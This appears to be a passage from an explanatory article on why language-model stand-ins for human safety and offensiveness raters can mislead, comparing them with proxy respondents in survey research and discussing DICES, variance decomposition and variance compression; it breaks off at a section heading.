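# When language model stand-ins for human raters fail: lessons from proxy respondents in survey research

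## Human raters, synthetic raters and what an evaluation estimates

An alignment evaluation measures whether an AI system behaves as its developers or users want, such as whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests or gives useful answers without insulting anyone. Evaluators cannot measure these qualities directly from a text, so they ask people, known as raters or annotators, to judge the system's outputs. Increasingly, they use a language model instead, called a synthetic rater. The quantity they want to estimate, such as the share of people who would object to a reply, is the estimand.

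Human raters do several kinds of work. In safety rating, a person reads an exchange and marks the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, usually against a written policy. In a preference comparison, the person picks the better of two replies to the same request. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, whose scores then steer the chatbot's training. In offensiveness rating, the person rates how rude or hurtful a text is, often on a five-point scale. Researchers who collect these ratings tend to care about who takes offence as well as how many do. One such dataset, D3code, covers 4,554 items and 4,309 raters in 21 countries (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*). Developers use ratings to label training data and provide reward signals as well as to evaluate finished models, so a mistake in the ratings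 can end up in a model's behaviour (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*).

The main arguments for using models instead are cost and scale. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Fallback to Frontline* that recruiting raters from every group whose view matters is slow and expensive, and sometimes impossible for small groups. Rare failures add to the problem because finding them requires many more ratings. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed past conversations with the new model, labelled the new replies automatically, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 would violate its harassment policy (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). At that rate, human raters would have to read about 100,000 replies to find nine violations.

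Research has moved the same way. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that under 1% used model judges before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their model judges against people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing human raters with models in low-stakes settings where the thing to be rated is well defined, but holds that expert ratings remain the standard for safety, which involves normative judgment.

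### DICES, a dataset with many raters per conversation

Researchers can see how a synthetic rater fails only if they know what a large and varied set of people would have said, and few datasets record that. Each item usually gets three to five raters. If 30% of people find a reply unsafe, three random raters will all judge it safe about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, is one of the exceptions. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two samples from about 8,000 conversations, each at most five turns long, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. In DICES-990, 173 raters in India and the United States each judged some of the 990 conversations, so each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings. In DICES-350, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations.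 This second design is even rarer, and it lets researchers follow the same person across every item.

For DICES-350, the team recruited raters from three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, then dropped 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters, 57 women and 47 men, gave 36,400 overall verdicts. By age, 49 belonged to Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. By race or ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

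Those verdicts were derived from the raters' answers to 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations, and raters answered each with "no", "yes" or "unsure". A single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the verdict was unsure. Just over 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

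Each of the 350 conversations also has a label from a trust-and-safety expert, and the expert disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. A synthetic rater that matched the experts perfectly would therefore get the raters' majority judgment wrong on about a third of the conversations.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation that divided its 104 raters. A user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Sixty-one raters judged this unsafe, 35 judged it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the Black raters, 70% judged it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters.

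### Three forms of synthetic rater

An evaluator could put a language model to work on that conversation in three ways.

In the common "LLM-as-a-judge" set-up, the model gives its own verdict. The prompt contains the conversation and perhaps a policy, and the model answers safe or unsafe. For GPT-5, OpenAI used "LLM-based grading models" to check replies against company policy. Those models judge compliance with the policy, in place of policy specialists. Problems arise when someone treats the same verdict as an estimate of what the public thinks.

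The model can also be asked to answer as a described person, which is called persona prompting. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) has models rate safety as people with given profiles, such as a college-educated Asian woman aged 18 to 25 in an urban area. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) put a real annotator's recorded characteristics before the text and compared the model's answer with that annotator's own. Applied to DICES-350, this method would yield 104 synthetic verdicts per conversation, one for each human rater.

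Finally, the model can estimate how a group would judge an item. This is perspective-taking, and the answer is a number that describes a population. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked for a percentage for every answer option, which gives a distribution in one reply.

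A model's estimates of how many raters would object and its answers when role-playing individual raters are different kinds of data, though they look alike in a spreadsheet. If a model is asked five times what share of raters would object, its answers may rightly all be close to 59%, but that closeness doesn't measure how much the raters disagree with each other. Identical answers from five role-played people, however, imply that those five people agree.

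### Self-report, proxy report and mode effect

In survey research, a self-report is an answer that a person gives about their own behaviour, state or opinion. Every DICES rating is a self-report, and when the rater belongs to the group under study, it also counts as a direct label for that group. Self-reports can contain errors. Oesterling and colleagues trained a small interpretable model on each DICES rater's labels and found that some raters called conversations unsafe because the user behaved badly, even where the chatbot's reply was harmless. Those raters had misread the task, so their labels record a real reaction to the user's behaviour instead of the chatbot's reply.

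A proxy report is an answer that one person gives about, or on behalf of, another. Household surveys use proxy reports when one adult answers for everyone at the address. The target is the person or group whose answer the proxy is meant to supply. A synthetic rater is a proxy whenever the estimand concerns people. Human proxies make systematic errors, so models may too. Role-play produces a proxy report about an individual, and perspective-taking produces one about a group. A model's own verdict also becomes a proxy report if an evaluator treats it as the public's view, even if nobody asked the model for one.

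A mode effect is a change in the same person's answers caused by how a question is asked or answered. For example, people admit more embarrassing behaviour on a private form than to an interviewer. The DICES questionnaire gives raters sixteen chances to say "yes", which probably produces more unsafe verdicts than one overall question would. Models show mode effects too. Hu and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions came closer to human answer distributions when they wrote out percentages than when the researchers used the models' probabilities for each answer letter.

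### What an evaluation may want to know

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the estimand. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *DOUBLY-ROBUST LLM-AS-A-JUDGE*, list means, variances and quantiles, each for all raters or for a subset. For the purposes of alignment evaluation, six estimands cover most cases:

- the mean rating, such as the 59% of raters who found the lynching-tree reply unsafe;
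- the full distribution of ratings, here 59% unsafe, 34% safe and 8% unsure;
- a subgroup's mean, such as the 70% among Black raters;
- one person's rating, which a personalised filter would need;
- the ranking of two systems, when a developer only has to choose the safer one;
- correlations between items, meaning whether the people who object to one reply also object to another.

A rater can get some of these right and others wrong. Suppose ten people, five with profile A and five with profile B, judge two chatbot replies. One A and four Bs object to the first reply. A different A and four Bs object to the second, and three of the Bs object to both. A role-playing model then answers for all ten and gives everyone with the same profile the same answers. No A objects to either reply, and every B objects to both.

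| Estimand | The ten people | The role-playing model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (share objecting), each reply | 50% | 50% |
| Distribution, each reply | 5 object, 5 do not | 5 object, 5 do not |
| Subgroup means, A and B | 20% and 80% | 0% and 100% |
| One person's rating, each reply | | correct for 8 of 10 |
| Correlation between the two replies | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The model matches the mean and the distribution exactly, but each subgroup mean is off by 20 points. It also gets the correlation wrong, so it predicts that five of the ten people object to at least one of the replies, when seven do. A developer using a synthetic rater that had passed every check on single replies would therefore underestimate how many users the chatbot would upset over a week.

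A judge can rank systems correctly even when its estimated means are far off, and small errors in the means can reverse a ranking. Suppose 30% of people object to system X and 40% to system Y. A judge that is too strict by 20 points on both estimates 50% and 60%, but still correctly identifies X as safer. If the true figures are 30% and 32%, a judge that errs by only two points on each can estimate 32% and 30%, which makes Y look safer.

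*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic field at a time in persona prompts given to leading models. For job role and education, the models reproduced the direction and roughly the size of the differences between human groups. For gender, they added a small difference that was not in the human data.

### Variance between profiles and within a profile

The ten-person example depends on where disagreement sits. Let Y be the rating of one item by a randomly chosen person, and let a profile be whatever the evaluator records about that person, such as age, gender and race. The variance of Y then splits exactly into two parts:

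Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|profile]) + E[Var(Y|profile)]

E[Y|profile] is the mean rating among people who share a profile. The first part is the variance of those means, which is large when groups differ. The second part is the average variance within groups, which is large when people with the same profile disagree.

If an objection is scored as 1 and no objection as 0, the total variance among the ten people is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for either reply. The profile means of 0.2 and 0.8 each lie 0.3 from the overall mean, so the variance between profiles is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance within each profile is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the two parts add up to 0.25. The role-playing model has the same total variance, so a check on total spread would miss the difference, but all of its variance lies between profiles. This is over-determination, meaning that the profile determines the synthetic answers more strongly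 than it determines real people's answers.

The lynching-tree conversation allows the same calculation on real ratings. Nine of the 25 White raters and 16 of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe. For these 48 people the total variance is about 0.25, of which 0.03 lies between the two groups and 0.22 within them. Race therefore accounts for roughly 11% of the variance, even though Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate how raters differ, and chance differences between such small samples probably inflate that share. Finer profiles would explain more, but each would contain very few raters. Crossing gender, three age groups and five racial groups gives 30 profiles for the 104 raters, or three to four people per profile on average.

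Other datasets give similar results. Hu and Collier ran regressions on ten sets of subjective ratings, such as toxicity, politeness and irony, and found that the recorded characteristics of raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variance. That total includes differences between texts, which don't matter when the question concerns a single text. In their offensiveness dataset, profiles explain 2.9% of the variance and texts another 29%, so profiles account for about 4% of the variance left after removing differences between texts. The same calculation gives roughly 1% to 15% across the ten datasets. These figures may be too low for particular items, because the regression gives each group one constant shift across all texts, and a group that is stricter about racist jokes and more lenient about swearing can appear average. In a survey on the 2012 American presidential election,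 by contrast, personal characteristics, including political attitudes, explained 72% of the variance in vote choice. A method that predicts votes well from a profile therefore has much less relevant information when it predicts offence.

The variance within profiles includes differences of opinion, but also slips, inattention and misread instructions of the kind that Oesterling and colleagues found. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from such noise needs more work. A synthetic rater that reproduced all of the human variance would therefore reproduce some mistakes.

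Synthetic raters differ in which of the two parts of the variance they can reproduce. A model that gives its own verdict, the same one every time, reproduces neither. Role-play can produce variance between profiles, but it produces variance within them only if repeated runs with the same profile give different answers. Perspective-taking can recover both parts for a yes-or-no question, because if a share p of a group objects, the variance within that group is p(1 − p). On a five-point scale, the group's mean is not enough to determine the variance within it, because a mean of 3 fits both a group in which everyone chose 3 and one in which half chose 1 and half chose 5.

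## What happens when one person answers for another

Statistical agencies use human proxies to save time and money, much as developers do with synthetic raters. An interviewer who finds one adult at home can ask about everyone in the household without having to come back. In the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), a large US Census Bureau survey, proxies answered in about a third of the interviews in the 1980s. *Self/Proxy Respondent Rules and Data Quality* (Biggs, 1992), a literature review for Statistics Canada, cites an American trial in which strictly requiring people to answer for themselves raised data collection costs by 4% to 6%.

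Researchers cannot tell from ordinary survey data how much accuracy they lose by making this saving. Interviewers turn to a proxy when the target is out, ill or unwilling to talk, and people who are out when an interviewer calls differ from people who are in. They are more likely to have a job, for example. If proxies report more employment than people who answer for themselves, Biggs points out, the reason may simply be that working people are rarely at home, and every answer could be correct. *Response Errors in Labor Surveys* (1987) makes the general point that, outside an experiment, a difference between the two groups' answers is no evidence that they would report the same facts differently.

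Even a clean difference between self-reports and proxy reports doesn't show which are more accurate. In a pilot experiment that Cartwright published in 1957, husbands reported far more illness than their wives reported for them. The wives may have known less about their husbands' complaints or grown tired after answering for two people, or the husbands may have exaggerated. We can't tell which without medical records.

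Jeffrey Moore of the Census Bureau reviewed this literature in 1988 and found little convincing evidence that proxies usually make more errors. In *Proxy Reports*, a 1990 paper that the Bureau put online twenty years later, Moore (2010) calls the common belief that self-reports are better "at best unproven". Schwarz and Wellens (1994), in *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding*, however, cite his 1988 review for the view that self-reports are generally more complete, although they too call most of the underlying studies seriously flawed.

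A decisive study would randomly assign people to answer for themselves or have a proxy answer for them, and would then compare both sets of answers with the truth. Each of the main studies does either the random assignment or the comparison with the truth, but not both.

### Checking answers against benefit records

Moore compared SIPP answers with the administrative records of eight benefit programmes, including food stamps, unemployment insurance and social security pensions. The records came from four states and showed who had received money each month, so they gave him the true answers, or something close to them. He could check about 7,550 people for the federal programmes and about 5,200 for the state-run ones.

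For Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash benefit for poor families, proxies missed more of the real payments than self-respondents did. Proxies failed to report the benefit for 77% of recipients, while recipients answering for themselves failed to report it 47% of the time. Yet proxies had the lower overall error rate at the first interview, with 0.9% of their reports wrong compared with 1.2% of self-reports. This is because respondents leave out real payments far more often than they invent false ones, so reports about recipients are more likely to be wrong, and recipients made up a larger share of the self-respondents. The records showed payments to 94 of the 3,541 self-respondents (2.7%) and to 22 of the 1,671 people with a proxy (1.3%).

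After separating omissions from false claims, Moore found that proxies left out real benefits more often than self-respondents in six of the eight programmes, while self-respondents more often claimed benefits they had not received in five. Few of the differences were statistically significant, and he calls the advantage of self-reports generally small. In the state-run programmes, though, proxies missed between 8 and 31 percentage points more of the benefits actually received. Each of those gaps is based on between 12 and 74 recipients with a proxy, and nobody assigned the proxies at random.

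Proxies and people answering for themselves both reported poorly. People answering for themselves left out between 24% and 57% of the benefits they received from the state-run programmes. Each group also failed to report more than half of the times somebody started or stopped receiving a benefit in the months covered by a single interview. Abolishing proxies would therefore have left most of the survey's errors in place.

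Moore also looked at conditions that should hurt proxies most. Their memories should fade faster, so they should do worse on events four months back than on last month's. They should also tire in large households, where they may have to report on several people. Neither prediction held up. Moore's explanation is that neither kind of respondent searches memory very hard and both estimate from partial knowledge and rules of thumb, so self-respondents make little use of their richer memories. Biggs mentions a more mundane possible explanation, that the target is sometimes in the room and tells the proxy what to say.

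If Moore is right, a self-report is better than a proxy report only when people use what they alone know. A human rater who hurries through 350 conversations may not do so, and a synthetic rater could then match that person's labels without matching the opinion they would have formed by reading carefully.

### Assigning proxies at random

In *Explaining Variation in Child Labor Statistics*, Dillon, Bardasi and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,344 households in seven districts of Tanzania to either self-reports or proxy reports, and to either a short or a detailed questionnaire about work. In the proxy households, they used a table of random numbers to choose which member aged 15 or over would answer for up to two others.

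In *Do Labor Statistics Depend on How and to Whom the Questions Are Asked?*, Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues (2010) found that, among adults, using proxies lowered the share of men counted as working or looking for work, the share of men in agriculture, and women's reported working hours. The errors seem to have come from proxies not knowing the answers. A large age gap between proxies and the person they answered for played an important role, while differences in gender and education mattered less. Participation rates varied by up to 10 percentage points across the four survey designs, but that spread combines the effects of the questionnaire and the use of proxies.

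For 566 children aged 10 to 15, the proxy effect was not statistically significant. Proxies reported that 61.7% of boys had worked in the past week, compared with 64.0% in boys' own reports. The figures for girls were 50.0% and 53.5%. After adjusting for household and personal characteristics, Dillon and colleagues estimate that using proxies lowered reported participation by 7.2 points, with a standard error of 4.7. They conclude that asking an adult produces much the same statistics as asking the child, and that self-reports are not worth the extra fieldwork, which they put at one more day for every two.

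The estimates don't support a claim that strong. An estimate of −7.2 with that standard error is compatible with anything from a drop of about 16 points to a rise of 2. The sample was too small to detect a moderate effect, though it was large enough to show that the short questionnaire lowered participation by about 16 points. The results for children and adults come from the same households and the same fieldwork, so the children's results aren't independent evidence against the adults'. There may still be a real difference between the two groups, because two-thirds of the children's proxies were their parents, who probably know more about what a twelve-year-old did on the family farm than about what a grown son did in town.

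*Are You Being Asked?* compares two national surveys that ran at the same time in Malawi. In one, interviewers spoke to each adult privately about that adult's own work. The other followed the usual practice, which allows proxies and lets other people be present during interviews. The usual practice missed a significant amount of employment, especially among women and when the question covered the past twelve months. Proxy reporting was one of the main factors linked with the omissions, but the whole gap can't be attributed to it because the surveys also differed in privacy. A woman who answers for herself may still not mention her earnings if her husband is listening.

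Random assignment gave a mixed result for disability too. In *Perceptions of Disability*, Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau (2004) had interviewers telephone 1,002 American households with at least two people aged 40 or over. One person in each household answered questions about themselves and another adult, including whether each had a disability. About two weeks later the interviewers called again, and in a random half of the households the other adult was meant to answer. In the first round, 16.2% of self-reports and 15.8% of proxy reports indicated a disability. In the second, the figures were 17.1% and 12.0%, a significant difference. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference did not appear in the first round because interviewers asked for the adult with the most recent birthday, a rule that lets household members decide who comes to the phone.

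Where these studies found a clear difference between how much proxies and self-respondents reported, the proxies usually reported less. These omissions shift the average, and a larger sample doesn't remove the shift.

### How closely partners agree

A proxy can be right about a population on average and wrong about most of its members. *Measuring the reliability of proxy respondents in behavioural assessments* therefore separates precision (how closely a proxy's answer agrees with the target's) from bias (a consistent tendency to report too much or too little). Low precision is acceptable for estimating a mean rating if the errors cancel out, but not for a personalised filter, which relies on each person's individual ratings.

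Sudman and colleagues measured precision by interviewing 200 pairs of partners in Champaign County, Illinois, by telephone, and they also conducted face-to-face interviews. Each person answered questions about themselves, and their partner answered the same questions about them as a proxy. Schwarz and Wellens reproduce the correlations between the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the proxies' answers rise and fall exactly in step with the answers people gave about themselves.

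| Average correlation between self-report and proxy report | Telephone, topic often discussed | Telephone, less discussed | Face to face, often discussed | Face to face, less discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and personal facts | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

(The text that accompanies these figures describes the attitude correlations as behaviour by mistake.)

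A correlation of 0.47 means that one set of answers accounts for 22% of the variance in the other (0.47 squared), so even for opinions that couples often discuss, a partner's answer leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. Agreement also varied widely by topic. In the telephone interviews, couples who often discussed the subject agreed closely about income (0.88) and about the target's view of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby (0.84), but much less about environmental groups (0.12). Partners also agreed more about activities such as drinking beer and eating out when they mostly did them together. The average correlation was then 0.62 by telephone and 0.78 face to face, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 when they did not.

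Agreement also depends on how much detail the question demands. Biggs summarises a British study by Martin and Butcher, which collected 1,324 pairs of answers. Husbands and wives disagreed about a spouse's occupation in under 10% of cases, even though the researchers sorted occupations into 222 categories. They disagreed about income in over 65% of cases when answers had to match to within £1 a week, and in 20% when answers only had to fall into the same £50 band. In a small American study of students who lived away from home, proxies in the parental household missed the students' wages in a quarter of cases. In under 3% of cases, they reported wages that the students had not mentioned. They were more likely to know about jobs with better pay and longer hours.

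Proxies can also seem to know more about their partners than they do, because partners often hold similar views. Lee and colleagues describe how proxies may start from their own answer and adjust it a little. A husband who gives his own opinion of the president as his wife's will often be right, but this method fails when he answers for someone unlike himself.

### How a proxy works out an answer

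Schwarz and Wellens explain many proxy errors with an idea proposed by the psychologists Jones and Nisbett in 1971. People tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's behaviour by their character. For example, a man who arrives late blames the traffic, while his colleagues decide that he is unpunctual.

Several things encourage the man's colleagues to see him as unpunctual. He remembers other mornings when he was on time, and they may not. They are looking at him, whereas he was looking at the road, and people tend to find causes in whatever has their attention. Seeing him as unpunctual also makes his future behaviour easier to predict.

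People who answer a survey for themselves can sometimes recall particular occasions. A proxy who wasn't there has to infer the answer from a general impression of the person. A wife asked how much beer her husband drank last week may think of him as a moderate drinker and turn that into a number of glasses. The less a proxy knows, the more the answer options can influence the estimate.

Bickart, Menon and Schwarz asked people to think aloud while reporting either their own or another person's attitudes towards political groups such as labour unions, environmental groups and the Ku Klux Klan. Proxies drew more often on what they knew about the person than on what they knew about the group. When people answered for themselves, 42.1% of the answers drew on features of the group and 14.0% on facts about themselves. When they answered for somebody else, 11.1% drew on features of the group and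 37.5% on facts about that person.

These proportions matter for anyone who wants ratings of particular texts. The rater in DICES who finds a reply unsafe is reacting to its wording and to the conversation before it. A human proxy for that rater would probably give less weight to the wording and more to the rater's politics, age or race. Persona prompting seems likely to have the same effect on a model, since the prompt contains little else about the rater.

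### Too consistent and too stable

If a proxy bases several answers on one impression of the target, those answers should agree with each other more than the target's own answers do. Schwarz and Wellens tested this on 132 people in a shopping district in Mannheim, Germany. They randomly assigned 65 people to rate how much they liked three political parties and 67 to rate how much their spouse liked those parties. The parties were the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU) and two parties on the left, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens.

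| Correlation between liking for | Self-reports | Proxy reports |
|---|---|---|
| CDU and SPD | −0.07 | −0.57 |
| CDU and Greens | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| SPD and Greens | 0.37 | 0.46 |

In the self-reports, how much people liked the conservative party was almost unrelated to how much they liked either left-wing party. The country had recently reunified, and many voters agreed with different parties on different issues. The proxies described their spouses as much more consistently partisan, disliking the left if they liked the right. The first two differences between the columns are statistically significant, but the third isn't.

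Schwarz and Wellens acknowledge that gender could explain this result. Of the 132 participants, 103 were women, so the self-reports mostly describe women's attitudes and the proxy reports mostly describe men's. If men's political views are more consistent than women's, the proxies may have been accurate. A second experiment avoided this problem by having both partners in 20 couples report on themselves and on each other. It paired general questions with specific ones, such as interest in politics with following election campaigns. The two answers correlated more strongly in proxy reports than in self-reports for six of the eight pairs of questions, but only one of those differences was significant at the 5% level. The test supporting the overall pattern treats the eight pairs as independent, although the same 40 people answered all of them.

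Proxies also reported less variation in behaviour than people reported for themselves. In the third experiment, 24 students gave a typical weekly figure for using library items, snacking and being late, either for themselves or for their partner. They then gave the highest and lowest weekly figures for the past month. For their own behaviour, the highest week averaged 4.38 above the typical one and the lowest 4.48 below it. For their partners, the figures were 2.87 and 2.81. The range was therefore 8.86 for self-reports and 5.68 for proxy reports, about a third narrower. Each condition had only about a dozen students. There was also no record of what anyone actually did, so students could have exaggerated their own extremes.

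In the fourth experiment, members of the same 20 couples reported how many hours of television they or their partner watched on an average day and how many they had watched the day before. The two answers correlated at 0.52 in self-reports and at 0.83 in proxy reports, a significant difference. People remember if they went out last night, but their answers about a partner's yesterday come closer to repeating their answers about the partner's average day.

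Other evidence on stability is weaker. When the same person answered both of Lee and colleagues' disability interviews, the answer changed in 8.2% of self-reports and 5.7% of proxy reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reinterviews for the American labour force survey, summarised by Biggs, found the opposite pattern. Answers about employment were most consistent when no proxy took part and least consistent when two different proxies answered. That comparison wasn't randomised, though, and the theory predicts only that each proxy will stick to one impression of a person, so two proxies can still differ.

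These experiments are small, and the evidence that proxies make people look more consistent than they are consists of several modest results that mostly agree. Still, the effect matters in practice because researchers often judge a set of questions by its internal consistency, assuming that answers which agree with each other measure something well. Schwarz and Wellens warn that this assumption fails with proxies, because the agreement may come from the proxy's single impression of the person.

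The party ratings show how badly the usual check can mislead. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of internal consistency, is 3r/(1 + 2r) for three questions with an average correlation of r. When the scores for the conservative party are reversed so that all three questions point the same way, the average correlation is 0.16 in the self-reports and 0.48 in the proxy reports, which gives alphas of 0.37 and 0.73. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum for a usable scale, so they would reject people's own answers and keep their spouses' answers about them.

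An evaluator who relied on such a check could make the same mistake with the role-playing model in the ten-person example, whose answers were far more consistent than the people's. Language models tend to produce answers that are too uniform, as the next section explains. The human evidence shows that people answering for someone else can also give overly uniform answers, even when they know that person well and are trying to help.

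If proxies know what is normal for a person but miss the exceptions, they should do better over long periods, when the exceptions average out. A survey of 271 German couples partly confirmed this. Self-reports and proxy reports of the number of books read for pleasure correlated at 0.14 over a recent period and 0.84 over a longer one. For days of work missed through illness, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.95. The correlation did not rise for eating out (0.66 and 0.59), probably because couples do it together and both remember it. But when the question asked directly about a usual week or month, which should have suited proxies best, the correlations were only 0.40 for reading and −0.05 for missed work. Schwarz and Wellens suggest that people did best when they combined a general impression with a few remembered occasions. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and each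 correlation came from 58 couples or fewer.

### Health proxies: what shows and what doesn't

Some patients are too ill or confused to answer questions, so in medicine a proxy is often the only way to get data. *The use of proxy respondents in studies of older adults* (2000) reviews 24 clinical studies of people over 60. Patients and proxies agreed reasonably well about physical health and everyday functioning, but their agreement about psychological well-being was fair to poor.

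Later work found a similar division. According to *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures*, Lapin and colleagues found that caregivers gave answers closer to patients' own on physical function, disturbed sleep and how much pain interfered with daily life than on anxiety and depression. In a study of people with brain injuries described in *Psychological Outcome in Young Survivors of Severe TBI*, proxies agreed closely with patients about how often the patients took part in activities, but less closely about how satisfied the patients were. The evidence on mental abilities is inconsistent. The review of older adults lists cognitive status among the topics with fairly good agreement, while Lapin and colleagues found lower agreement on it.

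Pain and poor sleep are private experiences, so the division isn't simply between body and mind. But they leave traces that other people can notice. A wife notices when her husband has stopped gardening or is up at three in the morning, though she may not notice that he is anxious if he chooses not to mention it.

Health proxies tend to report more impairment than patients do, whereas the proxies in the disability interviews and the benefit survey tended to leave things out. Part of that difference may again reflect who needs a proxy. Li, Harris and Lu (2015), in *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, studied Americans on Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, who could answer for themselves or through someone else. The proxies reported more limitations, but people who need someone to answer for them are probably sicker. Studies that compare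 patients' answers with those of their own proxies avoid this problem, and they still tend to find that proxies report more impairment.

In the study by Lapin and colleagues, caregivers gave worse ratings than patients on average, but between 16% and 24% of them rated the patient's condition as better than the patient did. Adding a constant to every proxy score would correct the average but make the scores for those patients less accurate.

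The error also depends on the caregiver's own life. In the studies of older adults, proxies with heavier duties and more stress described the patient's health and well-being more negatively. *Challenges and Recommendations for Proxy Reporting in Aging Research* reports the same pattern when proxies' answers are compared with patients' own, and that people who see themselves as good caregivers tend to give answers that fit this belief. When caregivers answer for two groups of patients, a difference between the groups may therefore partly reflect differences in the caregivers' stress.

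Some disagreement between proxies and patients arises because a proxy can answer two different questions. *Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports* distinguishes what the proxy believes the patient would say from how severe the proxy thinks the problem is. A daughter may know that her father would call his pain mild but believe that it is severe. Both answers can be honest, and the second may help a doctor, but only the first estimates the father's own rating.

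For drug trials, the US Food and Drug Administration discourages reports in which someone answers as if they were the patient. When patients can't speak for themselves, it prefers that observers report only what they can observe. For example, a parent can report that a baby cried but not how much pain the baby felt.

In *Do proxies reflect patients' health concerns about urinary incontinence and gait problems?*, researchers put proxies in the observer's role by asking how concerned they themselves were, rather than how concerned they thought the patient was. The proxies worried more than the patients about walking problems and less about incontinence, and agreement did not reach the usual standard on any measure. The proxies' answers were internally consistent, but they measured the proxies' own concern. A researcher who wanted to measure the patients' concern could not have detected the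 mismatch from that consistency.

Proxies do well on lasting, visible facts, such as a person's occupation or ability to walk, and on totals over a long period. They also do better when they took part in the activity or often discuss the subject with the person they are answering for. They can sometimes predict a political opinion from that person's general outlook. They are much less reliable on exact amounts, minor events, recent departures from routine, and feelings the person doesn't show. Checking a chatbot's reply against a written policy is like reporting something observed, because the evidence is in the text. Judging whether the reply would hurt a particular reader is close to the worst case for a human proxy, because it requires predicting a private reaction to particular words.

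## Variance compression: why synthetic ratings spread too little

People who answer for somebody else tend to make that person look more consistent than the person's own answers do. Language models have a similar effect on whole populations. Variance compression occurs when synthetic ratings spread less than the human ratings they replace. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues showed that models playing Americans described to them could reproduce known patterns in US surveys. Bisbee and colleagues drew attention to variance compression the following year. According to *Polypersona* (2025), Bisbee and colleagues found that GPT-based respondents varied less than real ones and gave different regression estimates. A researcher who relied on them could have drawn different conclusions about which characteristics go with which opinions.

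Later work has found that some models' answers vary almost as much as people's, but most of that variation is between profiles, as in the ten-person example.

### Matching synthetic respondents to real ones

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built synthetic versions of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each prompt listed 31 things the person had reported: their country, nine facts about their life (such as age, health and household income) and 21 ratings of personal values (such as following traditions or caring for nature). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the real people had already answered, on topics such as trust, politics, immigration and religion.

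Suchecki and Florès used regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes, separately for the people and for each model. The variance that the regression predicts estimates the variance between profiles, and the rest estimates the variance within them. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, taking the total variance of the human answers as 1.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
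|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Average share explained (R²) | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |

Gemini's answers have 87% of the human variance, or about 93% of the human standard deviation. That gap is hard to see in a chart, and an evaluator who checked only the total variance would probably accept Gemini. But its variance within profiles is less than a third of the human figure, and the profile accounts for more than three times as much variance as it does among people. This fault, over-determination, is separate from compression. GPT-5-mini's answers are more compressed than Gemini's but exaggerate the differences between profiles less.

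On some questions the synthetic answers spread too widely. When the models were asked whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, the profile-driven variance alone in both models' answers was 1.22 times the total human variance. Simulated respondents who value following rules agreed and the rest disagreed, far more predictably than real people do. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions and GPT-5-mini's on two. On interest in politics, the synthetic answers varied too little. GPT-5-mini described 89% of its respondents as "quite interested", compared with 33% of the real people. One real person in five said "not at all interested", an answer that the models gave 0.1% of the time.

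Some of the variation in answers among people with the same profile is noise. Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for a typical question, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of this variation to account for the whole gap in variance between people and GPT-5-mini.

The profile strongly influenced the models' answers, but the models did not predict individuals well. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the people it was imitating, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. A regression that used the same 31 attributes but was trained on other people's real answers reached 0.44.

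### What a narrow spread does to an evaluation

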